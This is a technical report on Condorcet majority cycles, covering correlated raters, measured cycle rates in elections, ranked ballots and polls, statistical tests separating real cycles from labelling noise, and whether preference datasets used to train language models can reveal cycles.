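The same outside pressures can make cycles much more common among raters who label pairs separately and much rarer among raters who submit complete rankings. In a complete ranking, pressure on one pair spills over to the others, because a rater who moves C above A must also change how at least one of them ranks against B, unless A and C were already adjacent. Koehler and Mossel represent such pressures with the inversion tilt model, in which a separate pressure acts on each pair. When the pressures are weak, requiring a consistent ranking multiplies their transitive part by 4/3 and their cyclic part by only 1/3. By this report's calculation, if the pressures on the three pairs are independent and equally strong on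 average, a very large group has a cycle about 2.5% of the time.

### Effects on the cycle rate

The table covers three items and large groups. The baseline is the 8.8% rate for independent raters under impartial culture.

| Kind of correlation | Effect on cycles |
|---|---|
| Shared standard of quality, independent mistakes | Rate falls to 0 |
| Conformity to the whole group, complete rankings | Rate falls, reaching 0 above β = 3/4 |
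| Shared pulls on single pairs, complete rankings | Rate falls to about 2.5% if the pulls are weak and independent |
| Uneven copying of whole rankings (urn, α = 1) | Rate falls to 6.25% |
| Influence from one partner, complete rankings | Rate falls to 7.1% at best, then returns to 8.8% |
| Equal copying of every rater | No change |
| Conformity on each pair separately | Rate can rise, up to 25% |
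| Shared pair-specific errors, separate labels | Rate rises towards 25% as raters are added |
| Three blocs with Condorcet's rankings, none with half of the votes | A cycle is certain |

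## How often do cycles appear in real elections and polls?

Cycles are very rare in large electorates. In *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox*, Barbaro and Kurella (2025) used surveys from 253 national elections in 59 countries and found no robust evidence that a cycle had prevented a Condorcet winner in any of them. Small polls lack a Condorcet winner much more often, although ties account for part of the difference.

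### National elections

Most ballots record only a first choice, which isn't enough information to detect a cycle. Barbaro and Kurella therefore used the Comparative Study of Electoral Systems, which surveys voters after national elections and asks how much they like each party or candidate on an 11-point scale. A respondent who gives A a 7, B a 9 and C a 6 counts as ranking them B, A, C. The data cover 212 parliamentary and 41 presidential elections between 1996 and 2021, with about 1,700 respondents per election.

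If a respondent gives two parties equal scores, the respondent counts as indifferent and adds nothing to either side of the contest between them. If a respondent did not score a party, Barbaro and Kurella put it last. When they instead gave it the median of its scores from other respondents, the frequency of cycles hardly changed.

A survey can show a cycle that does not exist in the electorate, or miss one that does. To account for this sampling error, Barbaro and Kurella used the bootstrap, drawing 10,000 new samples with replacement from each election's respondents and looking for a Condorcet winner in each sample. In a separate check, they added a random number between −1.1 and 1.1 to every score. This breaks ties, which make cycles rarer, but it also reverses some real preferences, including about 15% of those where a respondent rated one party one point above another.

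None of the parliamentary elections had a cycle instead of a Condorcet winner. In two of them, Hong Kong in 2012 and Slovenia in 1996, two parties tied for Condorcet winner, according to the *Electronic supplementary material to 'On the Prevalence of Condorcet's Paradox'* (2025).

In their January 2025 working paper, *On the Prevalence of Condorcet's Paradox*, Barbaro and Kurella found a cycle in only one presidential election, Peru's in 2011, and even there 70% of the new samples had no cycle. The published article adds weights that correct for groups of voters who are under-represented in the survey. With these weights, none of the new samples for Peru has a cycle, and Alejandro Toledo is the Condorcet winner in 97% of them. For Croatia's 2007 election, however, weighting raised the share of samples with a cycle to 11%.

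Finding "no robust evidence" of cycles does not prove that every election was free of them. The article's text describes only two parliamentary elections in which a noteworthy share of new samples had a cycle, Peru in 2011 (18%) and Iceland in 2003 (11%). The supplement also lists Hong Kong in 2012 and Latvia in 2018, at about 8% each. Ties may explain some of this difference, since the procedure checked each sample for a Condorcet winner.

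Triples give the clearest comparison with theory. Barbaro and Kurella found cycles in five of the 8,099 sets of three parties or candidates in the data, or 0.06%. The expected number is about 710 under impartial culture and about 506 under impartial anonymous culture. Triples from the same election overlap, so they are not independent, but that cannot explain a hundredfold gap. The count includes cycles among lower-placed parties, which occurred in four elections that had a Condorcet winner.

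German polls give a similar rate. *Estimating the Probability of a Voting Cycle* (Song, 2021) analysed 1,022 surveys from 1977 to 2019 in which respondents scored politicians from −5 to 5. Cycles appeared in 206 of 181,579 triples of politicians (0.11%). This count includes "semi-cycles", which appear to be cycles with a tied pair, so strict cycles may be rarer.

### Why case studies find more cycles

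Earlier research had suggested that cycles were much more common. Song cites a 2014 review by Adrian van Deemen of 47 empirical studies from 1955 to 2010, covering 265 elections. The review is usually quoted as finding 25 cycles (9.4%), slightly more than impartial culture predicts for three items.

However, these elections are not a random sample. Almost all of the studies covered only a few elections, and researchers have more reason to write about an election with a cycle than one without. Suppose 1% of elections have a cycle, and researchers publish all of those but only a tenth of the others. Out of 1,000 elections, they would publish 10 with a cycle and 99 without, so 9.2% of the published elections would have a cycle. Nobody knows the real publication rates, so there is no reliable way to correct the 9.4%.

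The older cases also include votes in parliaments and committees, where researchers often had to guess at unrecorded preferences. For national elections, Barbaro and Kurella found only two likely cycles in the earlier literature, in Denmark in 1994 and in the United States in 2016. Their own data are less open to reporting bias, because the survey programme does not choose elections based on whether they contain cycles.

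### Ranked ballots and online polls

Ranked-choice elections provide real votes instead of survey answers. In *BallotRank*, Todd and Volić (2026) tested a new voting method on four collections of ranked ballots and reported how many contests had a Condorcet winner.

| Collection | Contests | Average voters | Average options | With a Condorcet winner | Without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US ranked-choice elections | 538 | 70,794 | 5 | 99.6% | 2 cycles |
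| Australian elections | 328 | 48,475 | 6 | 100% | none |
| Scottish council elections | 1,070 | 5,125 | 7 | 98.7% | 14, of which 2 marked as ties |
| Online polls | 22,309 | 33* | 9* | 73.6% | ties and cycles not separated |

*Averages for polls that had a Condorcet winner.

The US collection includes 28 elections for officers of the American Psychological Association, and the rest are for public office. One of the two cycles was in a 2022 school board election in Oakland, California. Mike Hutchinson beat Nick Resnick by 299 votes, Resnick beat Pecolia Manigo by 557, and Manigo beat Hutchinson by 46. The other was in a 2021 city council election in Minneapolis with roughly 10,000 voters. Yusra Arab beat Cam Gordon by 225 votes, Gordon beat Robin Wonsley Worlobah by 73, and Worlobah beat Arab by 15. Two of these three margins are smaller than 100 votes, the margin that chance typically produces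 in an evenly divided electorate of that size.

Excluding the two ties, about 1.1% of the Scottish elections appear to have had a cycle at the top. For the online polls, the 26.4% without a Condorcet winner is only an upper limit on the rate of such cycles, because a tie can also leave a poll without a winner. In a poll with 30 voters, two evenly matched options tie 14% of the time.

Real ballots are often incomplete, so the results depend on how an analyst treats unranked candidates. A Minneapolis ballot, for instance, has room for only three candidates. Graham-Squire and McCune (2023), in *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022*, treat the candidates a voter leaves out as tied for last place.

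The measured frequency of cycles also depends on which elections are included. A candidate who is the first choice of more than half the voters is always the Condorcet winner, so a collection full of one-sided elections will contain few cycles. Graham-Squire and McCune included only the 182 US elections they could find in which no candidate had such a majority. An earlier study of 147 of these found only one without a Condorcet winner (0.7%), so cycles are rare even in competitive races.

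Boehmer and Schaar (2023), in *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections*, found more elections without a Condorcet winner in data that mostly do not come from people's votes. Their "voters" are things like weekly sports rankings, laps of a Formula 1 race, daily music charts and measures of a country's happiness. From each of 12 datasets, they generated 500 elections with 15 options and 30 votes, drawn with replacement. Overall, 86% had a strict Condorcet winner. The other 14% will include some ties as well as cycles, because the number of votes is even.

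Only 37% of the 500 elections based on city rankings had a strict winner. All 500 came from the same 12 quality-of-life indicators for 216 cities, so the figure describes that set and not city rankings in general. Under impartial culture, a large group has a Condorcet winner 51% of the time with ten options and 25.5% of the time with 27, so 37% with 15 options is close to what random rankings would give. The indicators measure different things, and a city that does well on one may not do well on another. They resemble blocs of raters who care about different qualities in a chatbot's answer.

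### Group size and closeness

In Todd and Volić's data, contests without a Condorcet winner are much more common in small electorates. Impartial culture predicts the opposite for three items, because its cycle rate rises with the number of raters. The data fit better with a population that has a consistent majority order, which a small group may by chance fail to reproduce. But the online polls have more options and more ties as well as fewer voters, so group size may not explain the whole difference.

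Song describes a simulation by Tideman and Plassmann that isolates the effect of electorate size. They used a spatial model, in which voters prefer candidates whose positions are close to their own. They fitted the model to real ballots and survey data and simulated a million elections for each number of voters. With 1,000 voters, 0.53% of the elections had a cycle, and the rate approached zero as the electorate grew.

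Close contests make cycles more likely, but one close contest is not always enough. Suppose the majority order is A, B, C. If the result between A and B reverses, the order becomes B, A, C. A cycle occurs if only the A–C result reverses, or if the A–B and B–C results both reverse and A–C does not. In the survey after Germany's 2013 election, the Christian Democrats beat the Social Democrats by only 799 to 772. The Social Democrats were the Condorcet winner in about a quarter of the new samples, but every sample had a consistent majority order.

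The closest three-way contest in Barbaro and Kurella's data was between the Dutch parties D66, VVD and GroenLinks in 2017. Among 938 respondents, D66 led the VVD by 15 respondents and GroenLinks by 35, and the VVD led GroenLinks by 8. Barbaro and Kurella argue that a cycle was practically impossible even here. Only respondents who rank GroenLinks first, the VVD second and D66 last would help reverse both of the two narrowest results, and there were only 50 of them. If 16 more people joined the sample, all of them would need to hold that ranking to produce a cycle this way.

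This argument understates how much a sample can vary. The bootstrap redraws all 938 respondents, which typically changes each margin by about 25 votes. A Gaussian approximation based on the ranking counts in Barbaro and Kurella's supplement predicts a cycle among the three parties in about 2% of new samples, but the supplement lists cycles in only 0.01%. The reason for the gap is unclear.

Even 2% is low for a contest this close. If the three parties were exactly tied in the population and the margins were correlated as they are in this survey, the rate would be only about 5%, compared with 8.8% under impartial culture. Most of that reduction comes from respondents who gave two parties the same score. Surveys with coarse rating scales may therefore produce fewer cycles than strict rankings of the same options.

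### Preferences along one dimension

Barbaro and Kurella attribute the rarity of cycles mainly to ideology. If every voter judged parties only by how close they were to the voter's own position on a left–right scale, preferences would be single-peaked, meaning that each voter would like a party less the further it lay from their favourite in either direction.

Single-peaked preferences over three options can't produce a majority cycle, because there is one option that no one ranks last. Longer lists can't produce a cycle either if there are no ties, since preferences over any three of the options are still single-peaked.

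With an odd number of raters, the Condorcet winner is the favourite of the middle rater when raters are arranged from left to right by their favourite option. Against any option to the right of this one, the middle rater and everyone to their left form a majority for it, because it is either their favourite or lies between their favourite and the other option. The same argument works for options to its left.

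Real preferences are seldom exactly single-peaked. Only 1.3% of the elections that Boehmer and Schaar generated were. They also cite a study of two sets of ballots related to Ireland's 2002 general election, each with nine candidates and more than 10,000 voters. Making either set single-peaked would require removing over 95% of the voters. The condition is very hard to meet with nine candidates because only 256 of the 362,880 possible rankings fit any given left–right order.

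Barbaro and Kurella rely on a looser version, in which the middle party of any three is ranked last less often than the other two. Their data generally fit this pattern. About 80% of the Dutch respondents had single-peaked preferences over the three parties, with D66 in the middle. However, random strict rankings would give 67%, because four of the six possible rankings put the middle party first or second.

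Barbaro and Kurella also show that respondents give lower scores to parties further from their own position. Left–right distance alone accounts for about half of the variation in scores. The figure rises to 83% only when the statistical model also allows for differences between respondents and between elections. In a separate analysis, describing the scores required three dimensions in 49% of elections and two in another 34%. The proof above requires a single dimension, so left–right ideology is probably only part of the explanation.

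### Is influence between voters needed to explain the rarity?

The low rates are strong evidence against both impartial culture and the urn model with α = 1, which predict cycles in more than 6% of triples in large groups. They are much weaker evidence that voters influence one another. The conformity model above its threshold predicts almost no cycles in a large electorate, but so do models of independent voters who share a left–right order or who draw their rankings from any population with a consistent majority order and clear margins.

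Song's German data suggest that the results of majority contests largely follow differences in popularity. Among 41,512 pairs of politicians with different median scores, the one with the lower median won the majority contest only 213 times, or 0.5%. This never happened when the medians differed by more than one point. Since median scores cannot form a cycle, a majority cycle must include at least one pair in which the winner's median is lower than or equal to the loser's.

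Films are a useful comparison because they have no obvious left–right order. Song cites work by Nicholas Mattei, who built three-way contests from Netflix users' ratings and found cycles in 0.04% to 0.06% of them. According to Boehmer and Schaar, only 0.03% of Mattei's contests were single-peaked. Cycles can evidently be rare without single-peaked preferences, probably because some films here are more popular than others.

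The surveys and ballots don't record how voters affected one another. A researcher could separate influence from shared ideology or popularity by asking the same people for their rankings before and after a discussion, and comparing them with a group that had no discussion.

The low rates also apply only to voters whose preferences form consistent rankings, because neither ranked ballots nor rankings derived from scores can record an individual voter's inconsistent preferences. Voters who judged each pair separately could make an error on one pair alone, which these data cannot show.

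A few polls have asked about pairs directly. Kurrild-Klitgaard (2001), in *An Empirical Example of the Condorcet Paradox of Voting in a Large Electorate*, found a majority cycle in a poll that asked Danish voters to compare possible prime ministers two at a time. Song describes a 2015 Monmouth University poll in which three possible candidates for the Republican presidential nomination formed a cycle. But polls with pairwise comparisons before Iran's 2017 presidential election found no cycle among the three leading candidates. These cases are too few to estimate how often cycles occur, and reporting bias may also affect them.

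## How can a real cycle be told from labelling noise?

A sample of raters can show a majority cycle that the population does not have. Suppose most of a population prefers A to B, B to C and A to C. An analyst asks a new set of independent raters about each pair, and each sampled majority matches the population's with probability p. A cycle appears if only the A–C result is wrong, which has probability p²(1 − p), or if A–B and B–C are both wrong and A–C is right, which has probability p(1 − p)². The total probability of a cycle is therefore p(1 − p).

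If each pair has one label and 75% of the population is on the majority side, a triple with no real cycle would show one with probability 0.75 × 0.25 = 18.75%. The table gives the rate for other cases, calculated here from the same formula.

| Labels per pair | 55% majorities | 60% majorities | 75% majorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 24% | 19% |
| 3 | 24% | 23% | 13% |
| 11 | 23% | 19% | 3% |
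| 101 | 13% | 2% | below 0.1% |
| 1,001 | below 0.1% | below 0.1% | below 0.1% |

Preference datasets often have three labels per pair. When the population splits 55–45 on each pair, majorities of three labels produce almost as many cyclic triples as coin tosses, which would make 25% of triples cyclic. An analyst therefore cannot conclude much from the share of cyclic triples without knowing how many labels each majority is based on and how one-sided those labels are.

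### Counting cyclic triples

A small invented tournament is enough to show how the usual measures work. Ten raters label each pair of four answers:

| Pair | Votes | Margin | Score-based part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 6–4 | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| A over C | 7–3 | +4 | +4 | 0 |
| A over D | 8–2 | +6 | +6 | 0 |
| B over C | 9–1 | +8 | +2 | +6 |
| C over D | 9–1 | +8 | +2 | +6 |
| D over B | 6–4 | +2 | −4 | +6 |

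Among four answers, A beats the other three, while B beats C, C beats D and D beats B. Statisticians call a cycle of three, such as B, C and D, a circular triad. When every pair has a majority, circular triads can be counted quickly by subtracting the number of transitive triples from the total. Each transitive triple has one item that beats the other two, so an item with w wins is the top item in w(w − 1)/2 of them. A has three wins and is the top item in three triples, while the other answers have one win each and are the top item in none. Four answers make four triples, so one is circular.

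Kendall and Babington Smith (1940), in *On the method of paired comparisons*, turned this count into a coefficient of consistence. If d is the number of circular triads among S items, the coefficient is

1 − 24d/(S³ − S) if S is odd, and 1 − 24d/(S³ − 4S) if S is even.

The coefficient of consistency equals 1 when there are no circular triads and 0 when there are as many as possible. In the four-item tournament, it is 1 − 24/48 = 0.5, no better than the average when coin tosses decide every comparison. With ten items that average falls to 0.25, so the same value is better evidence of consistency in a long list than in a short one.

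A simpler measure is the share of closed triples that are cyclic, which an analyst can calculate even if many pairs have no labels. Here it is one in four, the level expected if coin tosses decided every pair. Biologists use the same benchmark. *Female mate choice in convict cichlids is transitive* tests whether female fish choose consistently among three males more often than six times in eight. Beating this benchmark shows only that the choices are not random. For raters who rank all three items, the impartial-culture baseline is only 8.8%, so a dataset of rankings with 15% cyclic triples would be less consistent than random rankings.

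Counting circular triads also has a drawback as a measure of inconsistency, because a single reversed preference can create several of them. Slater (1961), in *Inconsistencies in a schedule of paired comparisons*, objects that Kendall and Babington Smith justified the measure only by its simplicity and convenience. Slater's alternative is the smallest number of preferences that one would have to reverse to get a ranking. Suppose four items follow the order A, B, C, D except that D beats A. Reversing that one result would restore the ranking, but the result creates two circular triads, the most that four items can have, so the coefficient of consistence is 0. In a ranking of ten items, one upset between the top and the bottom creates eight circular triads, whereas an upset between neighbours creates none. A test that treats triples sharing a pair as independent evidence will therefore overstate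 the certainty of its result.

### How large is the cyclic part?

Counting triads ignores the size of the majorities. *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (Jiang, Lim and colleagues, 2008) uses the margins instead. It extends the split into a transitive and a cyclic part from three items to any number, even when some pairs are missing. The method uses least squares to give each item a score, so that the differences between scores are as close as possible to the margins. The cyclic part is what remains of the margins after subtracting these differences.

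Every pair in the tournament has the same number of labels, so the scores follow from the margins as they did for three items. A scores (2 + 4 + 6)/4 = 3, and B, C and D score 1, −1 and −3. The score differences exactly match the margins in the three contests that involve A. They predict that B should beat D by 4, but D wins by 2, which leaves a cyclic part of 6. The other two contests among B, C and D also have a cyclic part of 6.

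The squares of the six margins add up to 188, of which 80 comes from the score-based part and 108, or 57%, from the cyclic part. That percentage is hard to interpret alone, because labels chosen by coin toss would put half of the total in the cyclic part with four items and 80% with ten. The absolute size of the cyclic part is more informative. With ten independent labels per pair, chance would add about 30 to it, well below the observed 108.

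Researchers disagree about how to interpret a large cyclic part. *HodgeRank with Information Maximization for Crowdsourced Pairwise Ranking Aggregation* (2017) treats it as mainly noise and outliers, and uses it to find labels that may be wrong. Jiang and colleagues point out that cycles may be inherent in the data, since groups can have cyclic preferences and so can individuals who weigh several criteria. The split cannot distinguish real cycles from noise, because it describes the margins and not how they arose.

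A further check is whether consistent raters could have produced the cycle. A rater with a ranking can agree with at most two of the three preferences in a cycle, so in any population of such raters the three majority shares add up to at most 200%. Condorcet's example, with two-thirds on each pair, reaches this limit. The limit is one of the "triangle inequalities" that *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* applies to patients' repeated choices. For up to five items, shares that satisfy all these inequalities could have come from some mixture of rankings.

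In the tournament, the shares for B over C, C over D and D over B are 90%, 90% and 60%, which add up to 240%. If the same ten raters labelled all three pairs, they cast 24 votes for the cycle. Ten consistent raters could cast at most 20, so at least four of the ten raters must have given cyclic labels. If different raters labelled each pair, the excess over 200% could still be sampling error.

### Testing for a cycle in the population

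A population has a cycle only if all three majorities are real, so the evidence for the cycle is only as strong as the evidence for its weakest majority. If a population were evenly divided on a pair, ten raters would favour a given answer by 9–1 or more only 1% of the time, which makes the majorities for B over C and C over D convincing. But they would favour it by 6–4 or more 38% of the time, so D's 6–4 majority over B is weak evidence. The tournament therefore provides strong evidence of a cyclic part but almost none of a majority cycle. Establishing D's majority over B at the 5% level would take about 80 labels with the same 60–40 division.

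An analyst who tests one triple chosen in advance doesn't need to correct for running three tests, because the cycle must pass all of them, but searching thousands of triples does require a correction, since some will pass by luck.

The bootstrap, which Barbaro and Kurella applied to elections, estimates how easily a result could have been different. *Irrational behavior in C. elegans*, a study of worms choosing between smells, uses a variant. The researchers drew each pair's preference 10,000 times from a Gaussian distribution centred on the measured value, and classified each resulting set of preferences as transitive or intransitive.

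In the tournament, about 63% of bootstrap samples show the cycle among B, C and D. In another 20% D and B tie, and in most of the rest the order is B, C, D. The 63% mostly reflects how often a 60% majority wins a vote of ten, so it is not the probability that the population has a cycle. A pair that is evenly split in the population but happened to divide 6–4 in the sample would give the same figure.

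#### Comparison with a score model

A different approach is to calculate how many cycles would appear if there were none in the population. This requires a model of the population, and the usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each item i a single score s, and the chance that a rater prefers i to j depends only on the difference:

P(i over j) = 1/(1 + exp(−(sᵢ − sⱼ))).

*Models for Paired Comparison Data* (Cattelan, 2012) reviews this model and its main alternative, the Thurstone model, which uses a normal curve instead of a logistic one. Neither model allows a majority cycle in the population, because the item with the higher score always has the majority.

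Under Bradley–Terry, two win chances determine the third, and *Modelling intransitivity in pairwise comparisons with application to baseball data* (2021) measures intransitivity as the departure from this prediction on the log-odds scale. If A beats B 75% of the time and B beats C 75% of the time, the odds are 3 to 1 in each case. Multiplying them gives 9 to 1, so A should beat C 90% of the time. With one label per pair, a cycle then appears in 11.25% of triples, compared with 18.75% if A also beat C only 75% of the time. The cycles should split evenly between the two directions, so a clear imbalance would be evidence against the model.

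To compare a dataset with the model, an analyst can:

1. Fit a score for each item to the observed labels.
2. Simulate new labels from those scores, with the same number on each pair as in the data.
3. Count the cyclic triples, and repeat this many times.
4. Check how often the simulated count reaches the observed one.

The fitted model for the tournament gives B a 60% chance against C, C a 61% chance against D, and D a 30% chance against B. Fewer than one in ten datasets simulated from this model contain a cycle. A chi-square test comparing all six observed shares with the fitted ones gives a statistic of 11.7, compared with an average of 3 if the model were correct. A value that large would occur just under 1% of the time under the model, so the test is more sensitive than counting cycles in the simulated datasets.

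Singh and Davidov (2026), in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, found a much larger gap between two tests in a simulation with 30 items, ten comparisons per pair and a cyclic part built from two triples. Their data recorded how strongly each comparison favoured one item, which gives more information than a choice between two. A test based on the count of circular triads detected the cyclic part only 8% of the time, barely above its false alarm rate of 5%. A test that added up the squared misfits on all pairs detected it 82% of the time. A normal-looking count of circular triads is therefore weak evidence that no cyclic preferences exist.

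A poor fit to a score model doesn't imply a majority cycle. Suppose 60% prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C and 55% prefer A to C. From the first two figures, Bradley–Terry predicts that 69% will prefer A to C, so with enough labels any test will reject the model, even though the majorities consistently rank A above B and B above C. Singh and Davidov rejected their score model in all nine seasons of American professional basketball they examined. This shows that some teams did better or worse against particular opponents than their overall strength would predict, but not that any three teams would beat one another in a cycle over a long series.

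#### Evidence that there is no cycle

Most tests take transitivity as the null hypothesis, so a failure to reject it may mean that the population is transitive or that there are too few labels. Toyoda (2026), in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*, instead takes as the null hypothesis that weak stochastic transitivity fails somewhere, so rejecting it is evidence that the property holds. Weak stochastic transitivity means that if at least half of choices favour A over B, and at least half favour B over C, then at least half favour A over C.

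For each triple and each direction of a cycle, the test measures how much worse the labels would fit if the population had that cycle. It then takes the smallest of these values, since one cycle that hasn't been ruled out is enough to break transitivity. If the smallest value exceeds 4.23, the analyst can conclude at the 5% level that the population is transitive. The threshold is the same for any number of items, because the hardest case to rule out always involves only three items, with two pairs exactly tied and the third unanimous.

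By Toyoda's formula, about 17 labels per pair are enough if every observed majority is 75–25 and the majorities fit one order. At 55–45, it takes about 420. Toyoda assumes that every pair has the same number of labels and that comparisons are completely independent, and leaves uneven and sparse datasets for future work.

### A consistent sample can still be wrong

A sample without a cycle may still misstate the population's majority order. In *On the (Sample) Condorcet Efficiency of Majority Rule*, Regenwetter, Adams and Grofman (2002) treated eight national election surveys from Germany, France and the United States as populations and drew 10,000 samples of each size from each survey. In every survey, samples got the majority order wrong more often than they contained a cycle, except where both risks were practically zero.

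| Survey and sample size | Cycle | Correct winner | Correct full order |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States 1996, 20 respondents | below 1% | 86% | 58% |
| United States 1996, 101 respondents | negligible | over 99% | 92% |
| Germany 1976, 3 respondents | 2% | 46% | 11% |
| Germany 1976, 500 respondents | about 0% | 66% | 65% |
| Germany 1976, 2,000 respondents | about 0% | 81% | 81% |

The German electorate was closely divided, and only 8% of respondents held the ranking that matched the majority order. Regenwetter and colleagues found that French Communists in 1988, by contrast, agreed so closely that samples of three gave the correct order 77% of the time. Cycles were rare in both groups, so the absence of cycles is little evidence that a sample is large enough.

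Cycles were rare partly because each respondent ranked all the options. If a separate group of 20 respondents had judged each pair in the American survey, about 2% of samples would have contained a cycle, according to this report's Gaussian calculation from the survey's vote shares. Cycles are therefore a slightly better warning of sampling error in data collected this way, but most sampling errors would still produce a consistent order.

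### What correlated raters do to the tests

All these tests treat each label as independent evidence, so they overstate the evidence when raters are correlated. If n raters have an average error correlation of r, they are equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent raters, which cannot exceed 1/r however large n is. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, nine AI judges had an average error correlation of 0.39, so they were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. Even a thousand judges with that correlation would be equivalent to only 2.6.

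Hossain and colleagues found that their ten judges provided about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. Ten independent judges with no real preference would all choose a given answer once in 1,024 trials, whereas three or four would do so about once in 11. Hossain and colleagues compare a test that pools all the votes with one that treats each preference pair as a single observation, and the pooled test makes the evidence look more certain than it is. The equivalent precaution for cycles is to treat each prompt as one observation, keeping all its triples and votes together. If 30 of 400 prompts with one closed triple each show a cycle, the rate is 7.5% with a standard error of 1.3 points, however strongly the judges are correlated within a prompt. This is the rate of cycles in the panel's majority, not the rate in a wider population of judges.

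Even a weak correlation between raters can change a conclusion. If the raters in the tournament had a correlation of 0.1 on each pair beyond what the scores explain, the variance of each margin would be 1.9 times as large. Dividing the misfit of 11.7 by 1.9 gives 6.2, a value that would be exceeded by chance about 10% of the time.

#### Resampling raters instead of labels

A bootstrap sample should contain whole raters, each with all of their labels. Drawing labels one at a time breaks the link between a rater's preferences on different pairs, and this link is what keeps cycles rare. Cattelan's main example gives an idea of how much it matters. A study asked 303 students in Vienna which of six foreign universities they would rather attend, two at a time. Three of the contests were close:

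| Contest | For the first | No preference | For the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| St. Gallen or Barcelona | 144 | 25 | 134 |
| Barcelona or Milan | 132 | 67 | 104 |
| St. Gallen or Milan | 140 | 28 | 135 |

The majority order is St. Gallen, Barcelona, Milan, so there is no cycle. Resampling each pair separately would produce a cycle about 27% of the time, according to a Gaussian approximation made for this report. Resampling students instead would give about 21% if each student's preferences across pairs were linked as they are under impartial culture. The published totals don't show how those preferences were actually linked, so they aren't enough to calculate the true figure.

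If raters come in clusters, the analyst should resample whole clusters. Five runs of the same language model form one cluster, as do annotators who worked from the same guidelines if other groups used different ones. With only two or three clusters, the bootstrap is not very informative because there is little independent evidence.

#### Shared errors

Resampling within one panel cannot expose an error that raters share on a particular pair, because the error appears in every bootstrap sample. Adding up the three pairs' majority shares sometimes helps, because consistent rankings cannot total more than 200%, while a unanimous cycle totals 300%. But if shared errors shift each pair to 66–34, the total is only 198%, which three blocs of consistent raters could also produce.

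To tell a real cycle from labelling noise, an analyst has to change something that would affect the error but not the preference. With AI judges, the analyst could swap the order of the answers, make their lengths similar, or use judges trained on different data. The analyst could also ask the same raters for a full ranking. Condorcet's three voters would still produce a majority cycle, but judges who all made the same error on one pair would have to remove the cycle to give a ranking.

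### Ties and forced choices

Kendall and Babington Smith designed their test for results without ties, and Iida describes the difficulties of applying it to results with ties. When there are few labels, how ties are treated can decide the outcome. Suppose each pair has two labels and each label is a coin toss, so that half of the pairs tie. If a cycle requires three strict majorities, 3% of triples are cyclic. If a tie counts as a win for whichever item completes the cycle, 72% of triples are cyclic. If ties are broken at random, 25% are.

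Singh and Davidov use the lenient rule, which they describe as more liberal, to identify 12 of the 30 basketball teams in the 2023–24 season as involved in cycles. The strict rule is safer for comparing datasets, provided the analyst also reports how many triples had a tied pair.

A rater with no preference is different from a group that divides evenly. Cattelan discusses models with a separate outcome for "no preference", including extensions of Bradley–Terry by Rao and Kupper and by Davidson. In Rao and Kupper's version, raters choose an item only if its perceived advantage exceeds a threshold. For the Vienna students, a Thurstone model with such a threshold gives a 61% chance of preferring London to Paris, a 28% chance of preferring Paris, and an 11% chance of no preference. Without the extra outcome, the chance of preferring London is 66%. Both models rank the universities in the same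 order, but Cattelan warns that results can differ when many raters have no preference.

Many labelling tasks force raters to choose even when they have no preference. This can add random votes to the margin, which matter most when the margin is small. If the Vienna students without a preference had chosen at random, St. Gallen's lead of five over Milan would have reversed 17% of the time, and almost every reversal would have created a cycle. Forced choices can also produce shared errors. If undecided raters all pick the answer on the left, their labels no longer cancel out.

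Forced choices can also make an individual look inconsistent. Someone whose ranking changes from day to day may prefer A to B on most days, B to C on most days and C to A on most days, even though each day's ranking is consistent. For this reason, *Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data* (2010) recommends abandoning weak stochastic transitivity as a model of transitive individuals. In *Commentary: "Neural signatures of intransitive preferences"*, Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015) similarly object to an index of intransitivity that Kalenscher and colleagues invented, because no model of choice behaviour underlies it. They reclassified the participants with two established models.

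### What a dataset must record

An analyst needs at least a set of closed triples, meaning groups of three items in which every pair has been labelled, with an identifier for each prompt and item so that the three pairs can be matched. If the labelled pairs contain no loop, some set of scores fits them perfectly, whatever the raters believe. Jiang and colleagues show that a loop of four pairs can also reveal a cycle, but without labels for the remaining pairs the analyst can't tell which three items form a cycle.

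Measuring a cycle and testing it also requires:

- **Every label, not just the majority.** A 2–1 result and a 200–100 result name the same winner but carry very different evidence.
- **A rater identifier.** For AI judges, this includes the model, its version and the prompt. Without it, nobody can separate individual inconsistency from a majority cycle or resample by rater.
- **Ties and missing labels as separate entries.** In the Vienna study, 91 students accidentally skipped the comparison between Paris and Milan, which is not the same as having no preference.
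- **The order in which the items appeared.** A preference for the first answer is one of the few shared errors that an analyst can check for afterwards.
- **How the pairs were chosen.** If a developer collects extra labels only where raters disagree, near-ties will inflate the cycle rate.

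## How often do human preference datasets contain cycles?

Researchers cannot measure a cycle rate in most public preference datasets, because few contain closed triples and some collect preferences in a form that rules out cycles. Published counts of cyclic triples in human labels are therefore very rare. The clearest reported case is a single cycle among chatbots' overall results, rather than among answers to one prompt.

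### Which datasets could show a cycle?

Anthropic's HH-RLHF, a widely used dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness, records which of two answers a crowdworker preferred. Chatbot Arena is a public website where users put a question to two language models and vote for the better answer. Both collect only two answers per prompt, so the answers to a prompt cannot form a cycle, which requires at least three.

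OpenAI's comparisons of Reddit summaries, published in 2020, often include several summaries of the same post. Three summaries form a closed triple if labellers compared all three pairs. But most pairs have a single label, so a cycle in a triple could easily come from a labelling mistake.

Other datasets contain scores. In PRISM, participants score up to four opening answers from 1 to 100. In Nvidia's HelpSteer2, at least three people score each of two answers on several qualities. A rater's scores always imply a consistent order, apart from ties. Averaging scores across raters also gives a consistent order, even if a majority vote on each pair of answers, based on the same scores, would produce a cycle.

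| Dataset | Answers per prompt | Raters | What each rater gives | Can it show a cycle among answers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 2 | 1 per prompt | A choice | No, there are no closed triples |
| OpenAI summaries | Often several | Usually 1 per pair | Choices between two | Only where all three pairs have labels |
| Chatbot Arena | 2 | 1 per conversation | A choice or a tie | No, only among models |
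| PRISM | Up to 4 | 1 per prompt | Scores | No, scores are consistent |
| HelpSteer2 | 2 | At least 3 | Scores | No, there are no closed triples |
| Community Alignment | 4 | At least 10 on 2,582 prompts | The best of four | No, as explained below |

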